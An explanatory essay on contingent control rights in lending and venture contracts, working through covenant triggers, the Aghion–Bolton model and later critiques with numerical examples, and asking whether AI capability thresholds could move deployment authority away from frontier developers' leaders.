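# Contingent control rights: contracts that move decision authority when a measured condition changes, and whether AI capability thresholds could do the same

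## What a contingent control right is and what it consists of

A contingent control right is a right to decide that passes from one party to another when a specified condition occurs. Lenders and venture capitalists have written such rights into their contracts for decades. Suppose, for example, that a company owes a bank $210 million and has promised to keep its debt below four times its yearly earnings. It earns $60 million a year, so the ratio is 3.5. If earnings fall to $50 million, the ratio rises to 4.2, and the contract lets the bank demand immediate repayment of the full loan, even though the company has borrowed nothing more and has made every payment on time.

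The company does not have $210 million on hand, so the bank can ask for concessions in return for leaving the loan in place, such as cancelling the dividend, selling a division, paying a higher interest rate or shelving a new factory. The bank has no seat on the board and cannot sign for the company, but decisions that management made alone last quarter now need the bank's agreement in practice. Economists call this stronger bargaining position "creditor control rights", as Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano (2018) explain in *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence*.

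The promise to keep the ratio on the right side of a threshold is a *financial covenant*. Breaking it is a *covenant violation*, which lets the lender demand early repayment, though the borrower has often missed no payment. Real loans have similar covenants. The software company Nutanix has to keep its total leverage ratio, a measure of debt against earnings, at or below 3.75, and the chipmaker Qorvo has a limit of 3.50. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Control Rights and Capital Structure*, found at least one financial covenant in almost 97% of 3,603 private credit agreements. More than a quarter of the listed US companies in their wider sample violated one at some point between 1996 and 2005, and such violations rarely lead to a missed payment or a bankruptcy. Violations have since become less common. Griffin, Nini and Smith (2023), in *Losing Control?*, found that the share of US public firms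 reporting one peaked at 18% in 2001 and was around 5% a year from 2012 to 2019.

### Why it matters who decides

The bank and the company don't specify at the start what the company must do if its earnings fall, mostly because they cannot list all the situations that might arise. Earnings might drop because a big customer went bankrupt, or because management spent heavily on a project that will become profitable in two years, and the sensible response differs. An *incomplete contract* is one that cannot say in advance what the parties must do in every situation, so it matters who decides. *Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) gives the example of IBM and Microsoft signing a deal in 1980. A complete contract would have needed a clause on what happens if the internet takes off. Another example is a biotech firm that is looking for a cure for diabetes when new research favours a different approach.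 The parties cannot decide when they sign whether the firm should change course, but they can agree on who will make that decision.

Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for this work, developed the idea with Sanford Grossman in the 1980s. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, separate the specific rights that a contract lists from the residual rights, which cover everything it leaves out. Their simplest illustration is a publisher who has ordered a fixed number of copies from a printer. New information makes a second print run profitable, and the contract has no provision for one. Whoever owns the printing press then decides whether it happens. The *residual control right* is this right to decide whatever the contract has left open, and for Grossman and Hart owning an asset simply means holding it. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights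 and the Nature of the Firm*, reduce it to a power of exclusion: the owner of a machine decides who may work on it, and people who need the machine will partly act in the owner's interest for that reason. (A lender's power after a violation is similar. It can take the money away, and people who need the money listen.)

Moving this right has drawbacks as well as benefits. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) illustrates both with a company considering building a power plant next to a coal mine. The company and the mine's owner sign a long contract for coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the contract doesn't mention it. The mine's owner can keep supplying high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig, and charge a high price for switching, because the plant has no other mine nearby. If the company foresaw this, it might never build there. It could protect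 itself by buying the mine first, which would let it decide what kind of coal to dig. But as an employee, the mine's manager would need permission to try her own ideas and might have to share the gains from them, so she would have less reason to come up with any.

In finance, the conflict is usually over the manager's *private benefits*, which are gains from making the decisions that she cannot transfer to anyone else, such as status or the pursuit of a vision. A founder may want to keep a failing company alive because she loves running it, while her investor cares only about the money it is losing. If the founder always has control, the investor may not get enough back to be willing to invest. But an investor who always has control may close a company that is worth more to the founder than closing it would save. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in 1992 that under some assumptions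 the best contract moves control between the two as circumstances change.

### What an outsider can check

Control can move only if somebody can enforce the move. Economists therefore distinguish what the parties can observe from what is *verifiable*, meaning provable to a court or other enforcer. In Grossman and Hart's model, each manager sees exactly how much the other has invested in the relationship, but neither can prove it to a judge, so no payment or right can depend on it. A bank may likewise be quite sure that a chief executive has lost interest in the business but be unable to prove it in court, whereas it could prove a ratio of 4.2 calculated from the company's accounts.

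The bank cares about whether the company is in trouble, and the ratio is an imperfect sign of that. Griffin and colleagues use terms from medical testing, calling a healthy borrower that breaches its covenant a false positive and a distressed borrower that breaches nothing a false negative. A stricter threshold gives fewer false negatives but more false positives. More than half of the violations in their sample ended with no consequential change to the loan. They treat those as false positives, reasoning that the lender took a closer look and found nothing worth acting on.

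Some theorists doubt that the gap between observable and verifiable has to matter this much. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that a clever enough contract can make the parties reveal what they both know. Hart works through a version for the coal mine. Suppose payment should depend on the mine's costs, which both sides know but no court can check. The manager announces a cost of 100. If the plant believes the true figure is 80, it can challenge her, and she immediately pays a large fine to a third party. She is then offered the chance to supply coal at 90, which makes sense only if her cost is below 90. If she accepts, she shows that she lied, and the plant receives the fine. If she declines, the challenge has failed and the plant pays a fine instead. Because the manager can foresee this, she does best to tell the truth from the start.

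Hart accepts the logic of Maskin and Tirole's scheme, but he knows of no real contract that works this way, even though they had published the idea eighteen years earlier. He concludes that real people are less rational than the scheme requires. A practical trigger therefore still has to be something an outsider can check.

### The parts of the right

The *trigger* is the condition that moves control, usually a measured figure crossing a threshold. When the condition is tested matters as much as where the threshold is set. The covenant in the opening example is a "maintenance" covenant, which means the borrower has to pass a test at regular intervals, usually every quarter. Bonds sold to the public may instead have "incurrence" covenants, which apply only when the borrower takes a particular action, such as buying another company. The threshold can also change. Qorvo may go up to 4.00 for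 four quarters after an acquisition of more than $300 million, and may use that allowance twice.

In lending, the borrower normally calculates the figure from its own accounts, so the party that stands to lose control reports the number on which control depends. If the limit is 4.00, a company at 4.02 has a strong reason to bring the figure down to 3.98. If many companies do so, the reported figures show *bunching*, an excess just on the safe side of the threshold.

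The *recipient* is the party that gains control after the trigger. If a single bank made the loan, that bank is the recipient, but large loans have many lenders, who may disagree. In "covenant-lite" loans, where most of the lenders have no regularly tested ratio to rely on, a majority of the lenders who provide the revolving credit line usually holds the power to waive a breach, change the covenant or declare a default, according to Practical Law (2019).

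Legally, only a few decisions move to the lenders after a violation. They may stop lending, recall what they have lent and start to seize collateral, but they gain no right to choose the company's chief executive. Their actual influence is much wider, because they can trade the rights they do have for almost any concession. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, found that chief executives leave more often after a violation. Venture capital contracts can formally transfer more. In some, the investor takes control of the board when earnings or net worth falls below an agreed level.

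The remaining questions are how long the new arrangement lasts and how the old one returns. A recent case shows that the answers can be untidy. On June 30, 2025, the trucking company PAMT breached a limit on its debt relative to earnings. FreightWaves reported in *PAMT wound up in violation of a debt covenant* (2025) that the breach started a 45-day "cure period" in which the company was not yet considered in default. The lender agreed to a waiver on August 7, before that period ended. By then the two sides were already working on a new limit, which PAMT expected to have in place by the end of September.

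A *waiver* is the recipient's decision not to use the control that a trigger has given it, and lenders commonly grant one for a fixed period. The talks about a new limit were a *renegotiation*, which is a change to the contract that its parties agree on after signing, often when a trigger is near or has already occurred. Waivers are very common, but the trigger still moves control to the lender, which usually checks the borrower's finances before granting a waiver and may ask for a higher interest rate or a partial repayment in return.

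### Fixed rules and permanent delegation

In a contingent control right, the condition determines who decides but not what they decide. Under a fixed rule, the condition determines the action itself, so the loan would fall due automatically at a ratio of four, whatever the bank thought. Because so many violations turn out to be harmless, such a rule would force many sound companies to repay immediately or negotiate a new contract. Its one advantage is that it doesn't rely on anyone's judgment or nerve, whereas a lender with discretion can make a mistake or let a borrower talk it into waiting too long.

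Permanent delegation has no condition, so the recipient always decides, whether the figure is 3.5 or 4.2. Nobody has to measure anything, and nobody gains by adjusting the accounts to stay under a limit. But a bank would then be making decisions for a healthy business that its managers understand better, and the managers would have little reason to develop ideas that the bank could veto. A contingent right spares the healthy company most of this interference, but if the figure that triggers it is easy to manipulate or has little to do with actual trouble, control will move at the wrong times or not at all.

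### The question for AI

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They run *capability evaluations*, which are tests of what a model can do, here mainly in dangerous domains such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Several have also published *capability thresholds*, which are capability levels at which the developer has said it will require further safeguards or decisions. *Deployment authority* is the power to decide whether a model is put on the market or into use, inside or outside the company.

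On paper, a capability threshold resembles a loan covenant, since both set a line on a measured quantity and are meant to have consequences when it is crossed. A developer's leaders may also have private benefits at stake, such as pursuing their vision for the technology or being first, that cannot be transferred to the public. A threshold might move deployment authority from those leaders to a safety body within the company or to an outside party, much as the borrower lost authority at a ratio of 4.2. That would require a test result that an outsider can verify, and a recipient that can judge what to do with a dangerous model and enforce its decision.

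## When contingent control beats fixed control: the Aghion–Bolton model

Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, asked whether a young company's decisions should be made by the entrepreneur who had the idea, by the investor who paid for it, or by one or the other depending on how things go. Their answer depends mostly on how much money the entrepreneur needs. If she needs little, she can keep control, and if she needs a great deal, she has to give it up. In between, the best contract may make control depend on how things go. A numerical example can show both how the argument works and a gap in it that another economist found ten years later.

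### The model step by step

An entrepreneur has no money and asks an investor to fund a project that costs K. Many investors compete to fund her, so the one she chooses will accept any contract from which he expects to get at least K back, and she keeps the remaining value. Both are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average payoffs, so an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth 50 to them.

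After the investor has paid, both parties learn how the project is going, which economists call the state of the world. The state is either good or bad, but a court cannot verify it, so the contract cannot refer to it. Vauhkonen (2004) restates the model in *Essays on financial contracting* and suggests thinking of the state as the project's underlying quality. A court can verify a signal correlated with that quality, such as short-run profits, so the contract can make control depend on the signal as a rough proxy for the state.

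Somebody then has to choose an action, such as continuing the project or liquidating it. The contract cannot specify the action either, only who chooses it. At the end the project yields money, which the contract can divide, and private benefits, which only the entrepreneur enjoys. The investor wants the action that brings in the most money. The entrepreneur weighs her share of the money against her private benefits. The best action for the two of them together maximizes the sum of money and private benefits, but neither of them aims for that.

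The entrepreneur and the investor can renegotiate after they see the state and before anyone acts. The entrepreneur makes a single offer, which the investor accepts or refuses. If he refuses, the original contract stands, so she never has to offer him more than he would have got under it, and she keeps the whole gain from any new deal. According to Vauhkonen, the main results still hold if the investor has some bargaining power too.

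### A worked illustration

This example uses invented numbers. The two states are equally likely. The investor receives all the money, and the entrepreneur spends any advance payment straight away, so she has no cash to bargain with later.

| State | Action | Money | Private benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Continue | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Good | Liquidate | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Bad | Continue | 20 | 50 | 70 |
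| Bad | Liquidate | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The project should continue in the good state and be liquidated in the bad one, which gives an average total of 130. But the entrepreneur always prefers to continue and the investor always prefers to liquidate, so each prefers the right action only half the time.

Suppose first that the entrepreneur always has control. In the good state she continues, and the investor gets 100. In the bad state she could also continue, which would give her a private benefit of 50 and leave him with 20. Liquidating would bring him 100, so she offers to liquidate if he pays her 80, and he accepts because he is no worse off. She takes the right action in both states, and total value is the full 130. But the investor expects only 60, the average of 100 and 20, so he will not fund a project that costs more than that.

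If the investor always has control, he liquidates in both states and expects 110. Liquidating in the good state is wasteful, because continuing would cost him 20 and be worth 60 to the entrepreneur. She would gladly pay him the 20, but she has no money and cannot transfer the pleasure of running her company. Total value is therefore 110.

If control instead depends on a perfect signal, with the entrepreneur deciding in the good state and the investor in the bad one, she continues, he liquidates, and they don't need to renegotiate. He gets 100 in either state, and total value is back to 130.

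| Who decides | Investor expects | Total value | Best arrangement for K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur | 60 | 130 | up to 60 |
| Depends on a perfect signal | 100 | 130 | from 60 to 100 |
| Investor | 110 | 110 | from 100 to 110 |

If a project costs 80 and the investor expects 100 under contingent control, competition makes him pay the entrepreneur 20 in advance on top of the cost. She also has an even chance of a private benefit of 60, which brings her expected gain to 50. Under investor control she would get 30 in advance and nothing afterwards. She therefore prefers the contingent contract, and the investor loses nothing by agreeing to it.

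If the project costs 105, she has to give up all control to get funding. If it costs 120, nobody will fund it, even though it could produce 130 in total, because 30 of that is private benefit that investors can't receive. Vauhkonen calls this progression from entrepreneur control through contingent control to investor control the "pecking order theory of control", a phrase he credits to Aghion and Bolton.

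### Why her lack of money drives the result

If the entrepreneur has 20 in savings, contingent control is no longer needed in the illustration. The investor can have permanent control. In the good state she pays him 20 to keep the project going, he ends up with 120 as before, and total value is 130. This is an example of the Coase theorem, the proposition that people who can bargain freely will reach the efficient outcome whoever holds the right at the start, so the allocation of control affects only who pays whom.

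Hart points out that the investor has cash, so he can buy concessions from an entrepreneur who has control. She usually can't buy them from him, since with that kind of money she could have funded the project herself. Entrepreneur control therefore leads to the right decisions, but the investor pays so much for them that he may not invest in the first place. Investor control raises plenty of money but leads to bad decisions, because the entrepreneur can't buy better ones.

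She could also raise more from the investor than the project costs and keep the difference as cash. Bolton (2013), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, lists among the model's predictions that an entrepreneur under investor control may benefit from building up cash she can later use to persuade the investor. In the illustration, a reserve of 20 is enough. The investor provides K plus 20 and gets 120 in the good state, including her payment, and 100 in the bad state, where she keeps the reserve. He at least breaks even if K is no more than 90, and the project continues exactly when it should.

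Real borrowers who have violated a covenant fall between the penniless entrepreneur and the one with savings, since they can usually offer the lender something in return for a waiver. In the model, the entrepreneur cannot get a waiver in the good state because the entrepreneur has nothing to offer.

### The general conditions

The entrepreneur's and the investor's interests need not conflict as they do in the illustration. If continuing in the good state brought in 130 in money instead of 100, the investor would choose to continue in the good state and liquidate in the bad one, so investor control would be best whatever the project cost. Economists then call money *comonotonic* with total value, meaning that ranking the available actions by either one gives the same order in every state. Alternatively, if the entrepreneur hated running a failing company and would close it herself, her private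 benefits would be comonotonic with total value, and she could safely have control throughout. Itay Goldstein, who teaches the model at the Wharton School, notes that the investor will fund her in this second case as long as the money from the efficient actions covers K on average.

Contingent control has a role only when neither of these holds, as Yerramilli (2011) also emphasises when summarising the result. Even then, the entrepreneur may be able to keep control in two ways.

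The simplest is safe debt. If the project will bring in at least K whatever anyone decides, she can promise a fixed repayment of K. In the illustration the worst outcome is 20, so a project that costs 20 or less can be financed this way. Because she keeps all the money above a fixed debt of 20 and all the private benefits, she makes the efficient choice without prompting. In the bad state, liquidating leaves her 80, while continuing leaves her only her private benefit of 50.

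The other way is to promise her a bonus for making the right choice. Liquidating in the bad state raises the money by 80, but she loses 50 in private benefits, so she will choose it if she gets 50/80 of the money, or 62.5%. That leaves the investor with 37.5. If a perfect signal lets the contract give her this share only in the bad state, he expects the average of 100 and 37.5, which is just under 69. That is more than the 60 he could expect from renegotiation, because there she takes the full gain of 80 for giving up something worth 50. It is still well short of the 100 he expects under contingent control.

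With more than two states, the same reasoning gives a cut-off. Hart ranks the states by how much damage an investor would do if he cared only about money. The investor should have control in the states where the damage is smallest, and the entrepreneur in the rest. The cut-off is set so that the investor just breaks even, so a more expensive project gives the investor control in more states. The cut-off therefore depends on how much the entrepreneur needs to raise as well as on where intervention would do some good.

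### How accurate the signal has to be

Real signals are sometimes wrong. Suppose the signal is correct with probability q in either state, so it is worthless when q = 1/2 and perfect when q = 1. Contingent control then has four possible combinations of state and signal.

| State | Signal | Who decides | Investor gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good, with probability q | Entrepreneur | 100 | 160 |
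| Good | Bad, with probability 1 − q | Investor | 120 | 120 |
| Bad | Bad, with probability q | Investor | 100 | 100 |
| Bad | Good, with probability 1 − q | Entrepreneur | 20 | 100 |

In the last row the entrepreneur has control when she shouldn't, and the investor pays her 80 to liquidate. Because each state occurs half the time, the averages are:

Investor expects: ½ × [100q + 120(1 − q)] + ½ × [100q + 20(1 − q)] = 70 + 30q

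Total value: ½ × [160q + 120(1 − q)] + ½ × 100 = 110 + 20q

The investor will therefore accept the contingent contract for a project that costs 90 only if 70 + 30q is at least 90, which means q must be at least two thirds. At exactly two thirds, total value is about 123, compared with 110 under investor control. If the signal is less accurate, the investor refuses the contingent contract and the entrepreneur has to let him decide every time. For a project that costs 80, a signal no better than a coin toss is enough, since the investor expects 85 even when q is one half. A project that costs 100 needs a signal that is always right.

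The two kinds of signal error do different damage, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. In a false alarm, the signal is bad although the state is good. The investor liquidates a healthy company after the money has been spent, which lowers total value by 40 but leaves him 20 better off. In a missed alarm, the signal is good although the state is bad. Total value doesn't change, because the parties renegotiate and liquidate anyway, but the investor loses 80, which makes it harder to raise the money in the first place. If false alarms happen in a fraction f of good states and missed alarms in a fraction m of bad ones, the investor's expected payoff is 100 + 10f − 40m and expected total value is 130 − 20f.

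An entrepreneur may therefore choose an oversensitive trigger. Suppose she needs 105, which is more than a perfectly accurate trigger can raise. A trigger that catches every bad state and also goes off in half the good ones gives the investor 105. Total value is then 120, still more than the 110 from giving him control outright. This may partly explain why lenders and borrowers agree on covenants that healthy companies often breach. The false positives that Griffin and colleagues describe cost much less than the model's false alarms, though, because the lenders left those loans largely unchanged, whereas the investor in the model always liquidates.

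### The missing condition

So far the investor has taken all the money. Aghion and Bolton's own contracts can instead give the entrepreneur a share, which she can trade.

Suppose that the investor always has control, but the entrepreneur is entitled to a sixth of the money. In the good state, liquidating brings him five sixths of 120, which is 100. She offers to give up her sixth if he lets the project continue, which also brings him 100, so he has no reason to refuse. In the bad state he liquidates and keeps about 83. His expected return is about 92, and total value is the full 130. This return covers the project's cost of 90 without any signal, although the project seemed to require one that was right two thirds of the time.

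Aghion and Bolton took this kind of contract into account. They argued that it stops working when K is high enough (above 92 in the illustration), and that contingent control is then better if the signal is accurate enough. Vauhkonen's (2002) three-page comment, also titled *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that this holds only under an additional condition. Aghion and Bolton had considered only shares that stay the same whatever the signal, but a contract that can move control when the signal changes can also change the shares.

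In his alternative, the investor always has control and the entrepreneur's share depends on the signal. In the illustration, she would get a sixth after a good signal and nothing after a bad one. If the signal is perfect, the investor receives 100 in both states and total value is 130, as under contingent control, so the two contracts can produce different results only when the signal is wrong.

The investor's return is in fact the same under both in three of the four combinations of state and signal. They differ when the state is bad and the signal is good. Under contingent control the entrepreneur is then in charge, and he ends up with the 20 that continuing would have brought him. Under Vauhkonen's contract he liquidates and keeps five sixths of 100, or about 83. Contingent control raises more money only if the first amount is larger than the second. Writing y for money, the condition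 is:

Φ = y(bad, continue) − y(bad, liquidate) × y(good, continue) / y(good, liquidate) > 0

The condition holds only if continuing preserves a larger fraction of the money in the bad state than in the good state. In the illustration, continuing preserves 20% in the bad state and 83% in the good one, so Φ is about −63 and the condition fails by a wide margin. It also fails in Aghion and Bolton's numerical example, where Vauhkonen calculates Φ as −25. No project cost in that example would make contingent control strictly better than investor control.

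The condition can hold, for example if continuing in the bad state brought in 90 in money and a private benefit of 5. Liquidation would still be better, by 100 to 95, and Φ would be about 7. But this company loses little by carrying on. The condition probably doesn't hold for a failing business that is burning through its cash, which is the case people usually have in mind when they think of lenders stepping in.

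Vauhkonen's comment makes the formal result much narrower than its reputation suggests, but it does less damage to the practical case for contingent control, because its alternative relies on free and instant bargaining. Under that alternative, the investor has legal control of even a healthy company, and the entrepreneur has to buy his permission to keep it open. She doesn't need his permission under contingent control if the signal is good. If negotiations take time, cost money or occasionally break down, avoiding them in good times has a value that the model leaves out.

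Vauhkonen's thesis also keeps contingent control, but extends the model to three states. The entrepreneur has control after a good signal, the investor has it after a bad one, and the two share it after a medium one. In Aghion and Bolton's version, sharing control amounts to giving it to the entrepreneur, since she can block everything until the investor gives in. Vauhkonen instead assumes that a disagreement leads to a coin toss over who decides, which he compares to a board where an independent member has the deciding vote. In his example, a compromise in the medium state yields 60 in money and 50 in private benefits. A coin toss would give each side an expected 45, so they agree on the compromise. If the investor gets all the money and the contract is written on the state itself, this three-way split is the best arrangement for projects that cost between about 33 and 73. He also shows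 that, for some values of the returns, it can still beat investor control when the signal is imperfect, even if the investor's contract includes shares that vary with the signal.

### Debt as contingent control

An ordinary loan works like the model's contingent contract. The borrower runs the company while she keeps up her payments, and the lender gains power over it if she stops. Aghion and Bolton count the case for allocating control the way standard debt does among their main results. They seem to have had this in mind early on, since bankruptcy is in the title of their 1988 working paper on the same subject, *An "incomplete contract" approach to bankruptcy and the financial structure*.

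Before this, economists had mostly described debt and shares by how they divide a company's money, with lenders receiving a fixed amount and shareholders the rest. On the new view, a company that borrows is also choosing who will run it in which circumstances. As Hart summarises it, shareholders make the important decisions while the company can pay its debts, and creditors make them if it defaults.

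The model fits debt contracts only loosely, however. Goldstein observes that control in the model moves in a bad state, whereas under a debt contract it moves when the company defaults. A company in deep trouble can still have enough cash for its next payment. Financial covenants narrow this gap because they resemble the model's signal more closely than a missed payment does. Goldstein also notes that the model yields few firm predictions about how the parties should divide the money, which is half the purpose of a debt contract.

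A default may not mean that the borrower is in trouble. Bolton describes later models in which a borrower who could pay chooses not to, because she expects to get better terms by forcing the lender to renegotiate. In these models the trigger is the borrower's own action, and a lender who sees a default has to work out whether she is unable to pay or unwilling to.

Bolton also concedes that the theory's notion of private benefits is "somewhat vague". In the original version, the entrepreneur and the investor instead disagreed about which investments would succeed, with the entrepreneur usually the more optimistic. She wanted to keep control in the states where they disagreed most and was willing to give it up where they disagreed less. If disagreement grows as a venture's prospects improve, this arrangement again looks like debt. Colleagues almost unanimously advised Aghion and Bolton to drop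 the idea, because contract theorists were not ready for incomplete contracts and differences of opinion in the same paper.

He also concedes that the limits on what a contract can contain are "somewhat arbitrary". The model assumes these limits, and Maskin and Tirole's revelation scheme suggests that clever parties could get around at least some of them. Vauhkonen reports that Aghion and Bolton had considered such schemes, in which the parties announce the state, and found that they do not achieve full efficiency in their setting. Zhu (2016), in *Renegotiation of Dynamically Incomplete Contracts*, tries to remove the arbitrariness by deriving the gaps in the contract from the parties' preferences. Zhu still arrives at debt, in the form of a contract that sets a preliminary division of the money, which the parties can renegotiate, and makes control depend on default.

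Aghion and Bolton also assume that the investor sees the state as clearly as the entrepreneur does, an assumption later models drop. Bolton complains more broadly that chief financial officers have made little use of any of this work because it gives them no method for calculating anything. He is more encouraged by the evidence on real contracts, including Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg's study of venture capital.

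### Control that moves in good times

In the model, control should move to the investor when caring only about money leads to roughly the right decision, which can happen after success as well as failure. Hart gives the example of a start-up that does so well that it outgrows its founder, whose creativity now gets in the way of professional management. Replacing her would be efficient, but she would resist because she enjoys the job, so the investor should gain control when the company performs well.

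Kaplan and Strömberg did not find contracts like this, and Hart suggests that the model leaves out effort. An entrepreneur who expects to lose her company if it succeeds has less reason to make it succeed. She also has a reason to manipulate the accounts to make a good result look bad, even if that wastes money.

An AI capability threshold would be a trigger of this unusual kind. A developer reaches the threshold by building a more capable model, which is what its leaders set out to do, so they would lose control by succeeding. They would also have a reason to make the model look less capable than it is.

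## Models of who should receive control

In Aghion and Bolton's model, only the investor can take over from the entrepreneur. Most large companies have at least two kinds of outside investor, lenders and shareholders, who would use the same power differently. Dewatripont and Tirole argue in *A Theory of Debt and Equity* (1994) that this difference is useful because a company can arrange for control to go to the party whose bias suits the circumstances.

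### The uses of a biased recipient

A lender gets no more than it is owed, however well the company does, and the shareholders take the rest. If the company collapses, the lender loses too. Lenders therefore tend to prefer safe actions, and shareholders risky ones. Suppose a company owes a bank 100. It can restructure, which has a known result, or continue, which has an equal chance of a high or low result.

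| News | Action | Company's value | Bank's average payoff | Shareholders' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Restructure | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Bad | Continue | 120 or 0, average 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Good | Restructure | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Good | Continue | 220 or 80, average 150 | 90 | 60 |

The bank would always restructure the company, and the shareholders would always continue, whatever the news. Restructuring is the right choice after bad news, but after good news it would reduce the company's total value by 30 while making the bank 10 better off. So the bank should have control after bad news and the shareholders after good news, even though neither cares about total value.

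The arrangement also gives the manager a reason to work hard. Suppose she values continuing the project at 20, and hard work raises the chance of good news from one half to four fifths. If the bank takes over only after bad news, hard work raises her expected benefit by 6. If either party always has control, she gains nothing from it, because whatever the news, the bank would stop the project and the shareholders would let it continue.

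For this purpose the bank may even need to be too harsh. If the high result were 190, continuing after bad news would be worth 95 on average, but the bank would still restructure for 90. That wastes value after the bad news, but a more lenient recipient of control would give the manager less to fear beforehand.

A tough recipient is especially useful when intervening costs money. Hart gives an example, based on preliminary work with John Moore, of a company that costs 56 to set up and soon earns 50. The manager wants to keep the cash in case of a later crisis, while the investors want most of it paid out. Forcing a payout costs 18, so a shareholder with full control would do it only if she gained more than that. The manager therefore pays out 10, just enough to deter her. The company is then worth 52.25 to investors, less than the 56 needed to set it up, so they won't fund it.

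Now suppose the company also owes a lender 20 at that point. The lender can seize the 20 plus its costs, and it has no interest in what happens to the company afterwards. The manager therefore pays the lender in full and keeps 30. The shareholder would gain only 14.25 by taking that 30 as well, so she doesn't. The company is now worth exactly 56 and gets its funding, and neither investor has to intervene.

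However, a side deal could undo the threat. If the manager paid the lender only 10, the lender would gain 10 by stepping in and the shareholder would lose about 16. The shareholder would do better to pay off the lender, and a manager who expected this would have no reason to pay. Hart replies that this depends on the order of events, and that a shareholder who must decide before the manager does will leave the threat in place.

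The theory also depends on the assumption that intervention makes the company safer. Yerramilli (2011), in *Moral hazard, hold-up, and the optimal allocation of control rights*, notes that Berkovitch and Israel reversed this assumption in 1996 and got the opposite result, in which shareholders are active and creditors passive. Dewatripont and Tirole acknowledge that a single outsider with a sufficiently elaborate incentive scheme could make the right choices without a transfer of control.

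The terms of the loan can change the lender's bias too. If the company in the table owed the bank more than 160, the bank would choose to continue after good news, because it would share in the high result. *Covenants, Interest Rates, and the Cost of Debt* (Hiemann, 2020) shows that a higher interest rate brings the lender's interests closer to those of the company as a whole but gives the borrower more reason to gamble. Some borrowers are therefore best off with strict covenants and low interest, and others with looser covenants and higher interest.

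### Why success should not cost the manager control

In Aghion and Bolton's model, control can move to the investor in good times. Yerramilli's model rules this out without assuming that the manager enjoys running the company or that lenders are cautious. The manager's effort raises the chance that the venture turns out well, but after she has made that effort, each side can exploit the other. If the venture is healthy, an investor with control can threaten to liquidate it unless the manager gives up part of her reward. If it has failed, a manager with control can refuse to liquidate until the investor pays her.

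That second payment rewards failure, so the manager should never have control after poor figures. The optimal contract therefore either always gives the investor control or lets the manager keep it only when the figures are good.

The contingent version protects a successful manager from blackmail, but it sometimes pays the manager of a failed venture because the figures look good. It therefore works best when the figures are accurate and the investor is a strong bargainer. It also suits safer ventures better than those unlikely to succeed.

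The objection that losing control after success discourages effort is weaker for an AI capability threshold if the threshold is partly meant to slow the development of dangerous capabilities.

### What giving up control reveals

In these models, the investor and the manager see the same news, but in practice founders usually know more about their ventures than investors do. Dessein (2004) argues in *Information and Control in Ventures and Alliances* that founders with good prospects give up control because they know more, even though their knowledge might seem a good reason to let them decide.

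Suppose a founder must put in resources worth 20 and values carrying out her project at 50, so she wants funding even if she knows the project is hopeless. Before the main decision, the investor sees an early report, which is unfavourable for 10% of sound projects and 70% of hopeless ones. If the investor can stop the project after an unfavourable report, a founder with a sound project expects 45 in return for her 20, but one with a hopeless project expects only 15 and does not seek funding. By offering control, the founder with a sound project shows that her interests match the investor's, and she can get better financial terms. Dessein assumes that the average project could get funding with the founder in charge, so his result does not depend on the shortage of money that drives Aghion and Bolton's.

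However, the signal becomes weaker when investors trust it. An investor who believes that only sound founders offer control may ignore a mildly unfavourable report, so hopeless founders have less to fear from offering it too. To deter them, sound founders have to hand over more control, even though the investor uses it less. An investor with strong contractual rights may therefore interfere very little, so it is hard to tell from the contract alone who runs the company.

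Dessein then lets control depend on measured performance. This is better than giving the investor control at random, because sound projects seldom produce bad figures. Founders of sound projects therefore face fewer mistaken interventions, while the threat of intervention in hopeless projects stays as strong as before.

*Design and Renegotiation of Debt Covenants* (Gârleanu and Zwiebel, 2009) applies a similar argument to loans. It tries to explain why lenders often relax covenants in return for a concession, while borrowers rarely sell lenders new restrictions. If the parties only wanted to renegotiate as little as possible, we would expect to see both kinds of change.

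In the model, a company may later have an opportunity to expand. The owner and the lender will both be able to tell whether expanding is worthwhile overall. But expanding also shifts value from the lender to the owner, for example by making the company riskier, and only the owner knows how much unless the lender pays to investigate. If the owner keeps the right to expand, the lender has to guess how much it will lose and charge for that in advance. Owners who could take little from the lender don't want to pay for those who could take a lot, so they offer the lender a veto instead. The lender can then wait to investigate until a worthwhile expansion comes up, and sell its permission.

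The less informed party thus starts with more rights than it would have if both sides had the same information, and later gives many of them up. Gârleanu and Zwiebel's 2003 draft describes the same pattern in fixed-price procurement. The customer, who knows less than the contractor about the likely costs, can veto changes to the plans but often agrees to pay extra for them.

The pattern fits waivers better than lasting changes. Luneva (2025), in *Explaining Debt Covenant Amendments*, found that about 29% of a random sample of US loan contracts had at least one long-term change to a financial covenant. These changes tightened the covenant more often than they loosened it, and 43% were made when the borrower had violated nothing. Gârleanu and Zwiebel had noticed some tightening in earlier studies and suggested that lenders were giving up a covenant that currently constrained the borrower in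 exchange for stricter ones that did not yet do so. This explanation is less natural when the borrower was not in breach.

### What the right recipient is worth

*Sophisticated Borrowing Constraints and Macroeconomic Dynamics* (Ebsim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of contingent creditor control fitted to data on US companies. In the model, creditors take over when debt exceeds 3.5 times annual earnings, and managers regain control after about nine quarters on average. Managers divert some capital to projects that they enjoy but that produce nothing. Creditors stop this, but they also barely increase investment when the company becomes more productive.

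Ebsim and colleagues then compare the company's value to shareholders under creditor control and under manager control. It is higher under creditor control when earnings are low relative to debt, near or beyond the covenant limit, and higher under manager control elsewhere, which includes most situations companies face. The combined value for shareholders and creditors follows the same pattern.

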